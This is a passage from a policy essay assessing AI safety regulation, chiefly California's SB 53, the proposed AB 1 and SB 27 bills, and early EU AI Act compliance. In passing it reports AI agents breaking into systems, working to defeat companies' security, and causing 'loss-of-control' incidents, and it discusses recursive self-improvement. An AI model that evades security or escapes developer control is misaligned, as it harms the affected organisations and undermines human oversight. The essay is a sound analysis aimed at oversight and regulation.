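Mehta concedes that the scores are "estimates layered on estimates" and might give false assurance. AI has no balance sheet to audit, its cycles last weeks or months instead of years, and no central bank can step in after a failure. A government could also use the reports to spy on companies or punish ones it dislikes. To limit this, Mehta would restrict what officials may do with the data, allow appeals to the courts and make the system expire unless the legislature renews it.

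Nobody has tested any of this yet. The warning system looks useful even if the scores don't work, since Anthropic found its 2026 break-ins only because OpenAI had published one. Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot. Lawmakers should not put the scores in any statute until the pilot shows that two evaluators give the same model roughly the same score.

### What the first year shows

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to say how the new laws would affect risk management or actual risk. By December, there was much evidence about documents but very little about risk.

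The laws have produced paperwork, such as Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores what developers disclose, found signs that the code had affected the content of companies' disclosures, but its researchers did not believe the code had changed the amount of transparency they measured, because the code was so recent. One of the index's leaders also helped write the code.

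About a month after some of the EU AI Act's transparency duties took effect, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined what people who share models and data on Hugging Face write about the Act. Of the 1,394 documentation pages that mention it, 1,128 (81%) mostly contain short statements about compliance and who is responsible for it, without explaining how to achieve it. A few owners claimed that the Act did not apply to them, partly because they had misread it. Most of these publishers are not frontier developers, and some may comply without naming the Act, but the findings suggest that a legal duty can quickly lead to boilerplate.

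Enforcement has barely started. The Commission has so far only requested information, and no fine under SB 53 is publicly known. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now thinks California should have kept the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed.

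SB 53 has disappointed most as a source of evidence, which is the role Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend it for. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) points out that much of what is known about the recent loss-of-control incidents came from companies' voluntary reports. State officials may know more than the public, since large developers send them confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

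None of this shows whether the risk has fallen. A count of incidents alone can't show it, because companies that search harder find more incidents and companies run more agents every year. Suppose developers find four break-ins in 10 million agent runs one year and six in 30 million the next. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 per million runs. A regulator that wants to know whether its law works should collect the number of runs as well as incidents.

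It should also record how long companies take to notice a break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the one at the Medicare portal. If developers typically took a day by 2028, detection would have improved, though not necessarily because of the law. Researchers could partly test the law's effect by comparing how carefully a company treats models just above and just below the compute threshold, though the result would be rough with so few models.

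### Two attempts to revise SB 53

California moved to revise its rules before its scheduled review. In the preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, Governor Newsom cited AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. The order led to recommendations on 18 November, in which he proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. On 7 December, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, legislators introduced two bills that build on the recommendations.

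AB 1, Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, rewrites SB 53. The table draws on her summary, Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) for the compute threshold, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) for the emergency orders.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 |
| Heavier duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Those spending over $100 million a year on frontier research |
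| Incidents like the summer's break-ins | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 24 hours, or one hour |
| Risk assessment | The company describes its approach | Required before internal use and before release |
| Outside checks | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns to each large developer |
| Emergency power | None | The Office of Emergency Services can suspend training, use or release |

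AB 1 follows the order of introduction fairly well, because its evaluators would come to companies that already have frameworks. It also corrects a fault that a real event exposed, which is the best reason to amend a new law. Companies can fairly complain that they have only just adapted to SB 53, but a company that reports honestly should be able to report within 24 hours if the first report can be short.

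Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is much more ambitious. It aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed makes this concern more plausible. From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing that goes to frontier research. Lifland and colleagues describe a second limit that would start the same day, a waiting period after each change to a model. During that period, the company could sell the model but not use it to automate its own research. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the waiting period blank for now.

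The dates in SB 27 reverse the sensible order. Independent verification of companies' reports on their computing would begin on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit them in the meantime. Developers could also choose how to count. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half for customers. If it serves customers with 8-bit arithmetic, which lets each chip do about twice as many operations, research makes up only

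1 / (1 + 2) = 33%

of the total. The company would comply with a 40% cap without moving a single chip. Lifland and colleagues list this among their concerns, although they support the bill. They worry more that developers could do their research with models below 10^25 operations, which the bill exempts.

SB 27 also delegates more than AB 1. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. From July 2027 the office could also limit the pace of AI progress in other ways. An office that mainly deals with fires and earthquakes would then decide how fast a major industry may do research. The legislature should at least set the range for each cap and start verification on the day the limits take effect.

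The bills have political support but little time. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January on AI safety legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, 87 days before SB 27's limits are due to begin in April. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, so meeting that date would require a two-thirds vote in each house. Newsweek adds that the bills could conflict with the draft Great American AI Act, though the main federal proposals since then would leave stronger state laws in place.

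### Signs that the rules are working

An outsider can't read confidential reports but can still look for signs such as these:

- The regulator has sent back at least one framework and published its reasons. If it has accepted every framework without comment, it may not be reading them.
- A developer has delayed or restricted a model and pointed to its own risk assessment as the reason.
- Incidents appear in official totals before journalists find them. A total of zero in a year of newspaper reports about break-ins is a bad sign.
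- Frameworks contain more numbers and dates each year, and companies explain what they removed. Researchers can compare archived copies, and *Silent Revision* (2026) is a study of changes that developers did not disclose.
- Some audit reports contain findings that embarrassed the company that was audited.
- The regulator employs people who can test a model themselves, and they have done so.
- Officials have changed a threshold or a test because of evidence, including at least once to drop a requirement that achieved nothing.
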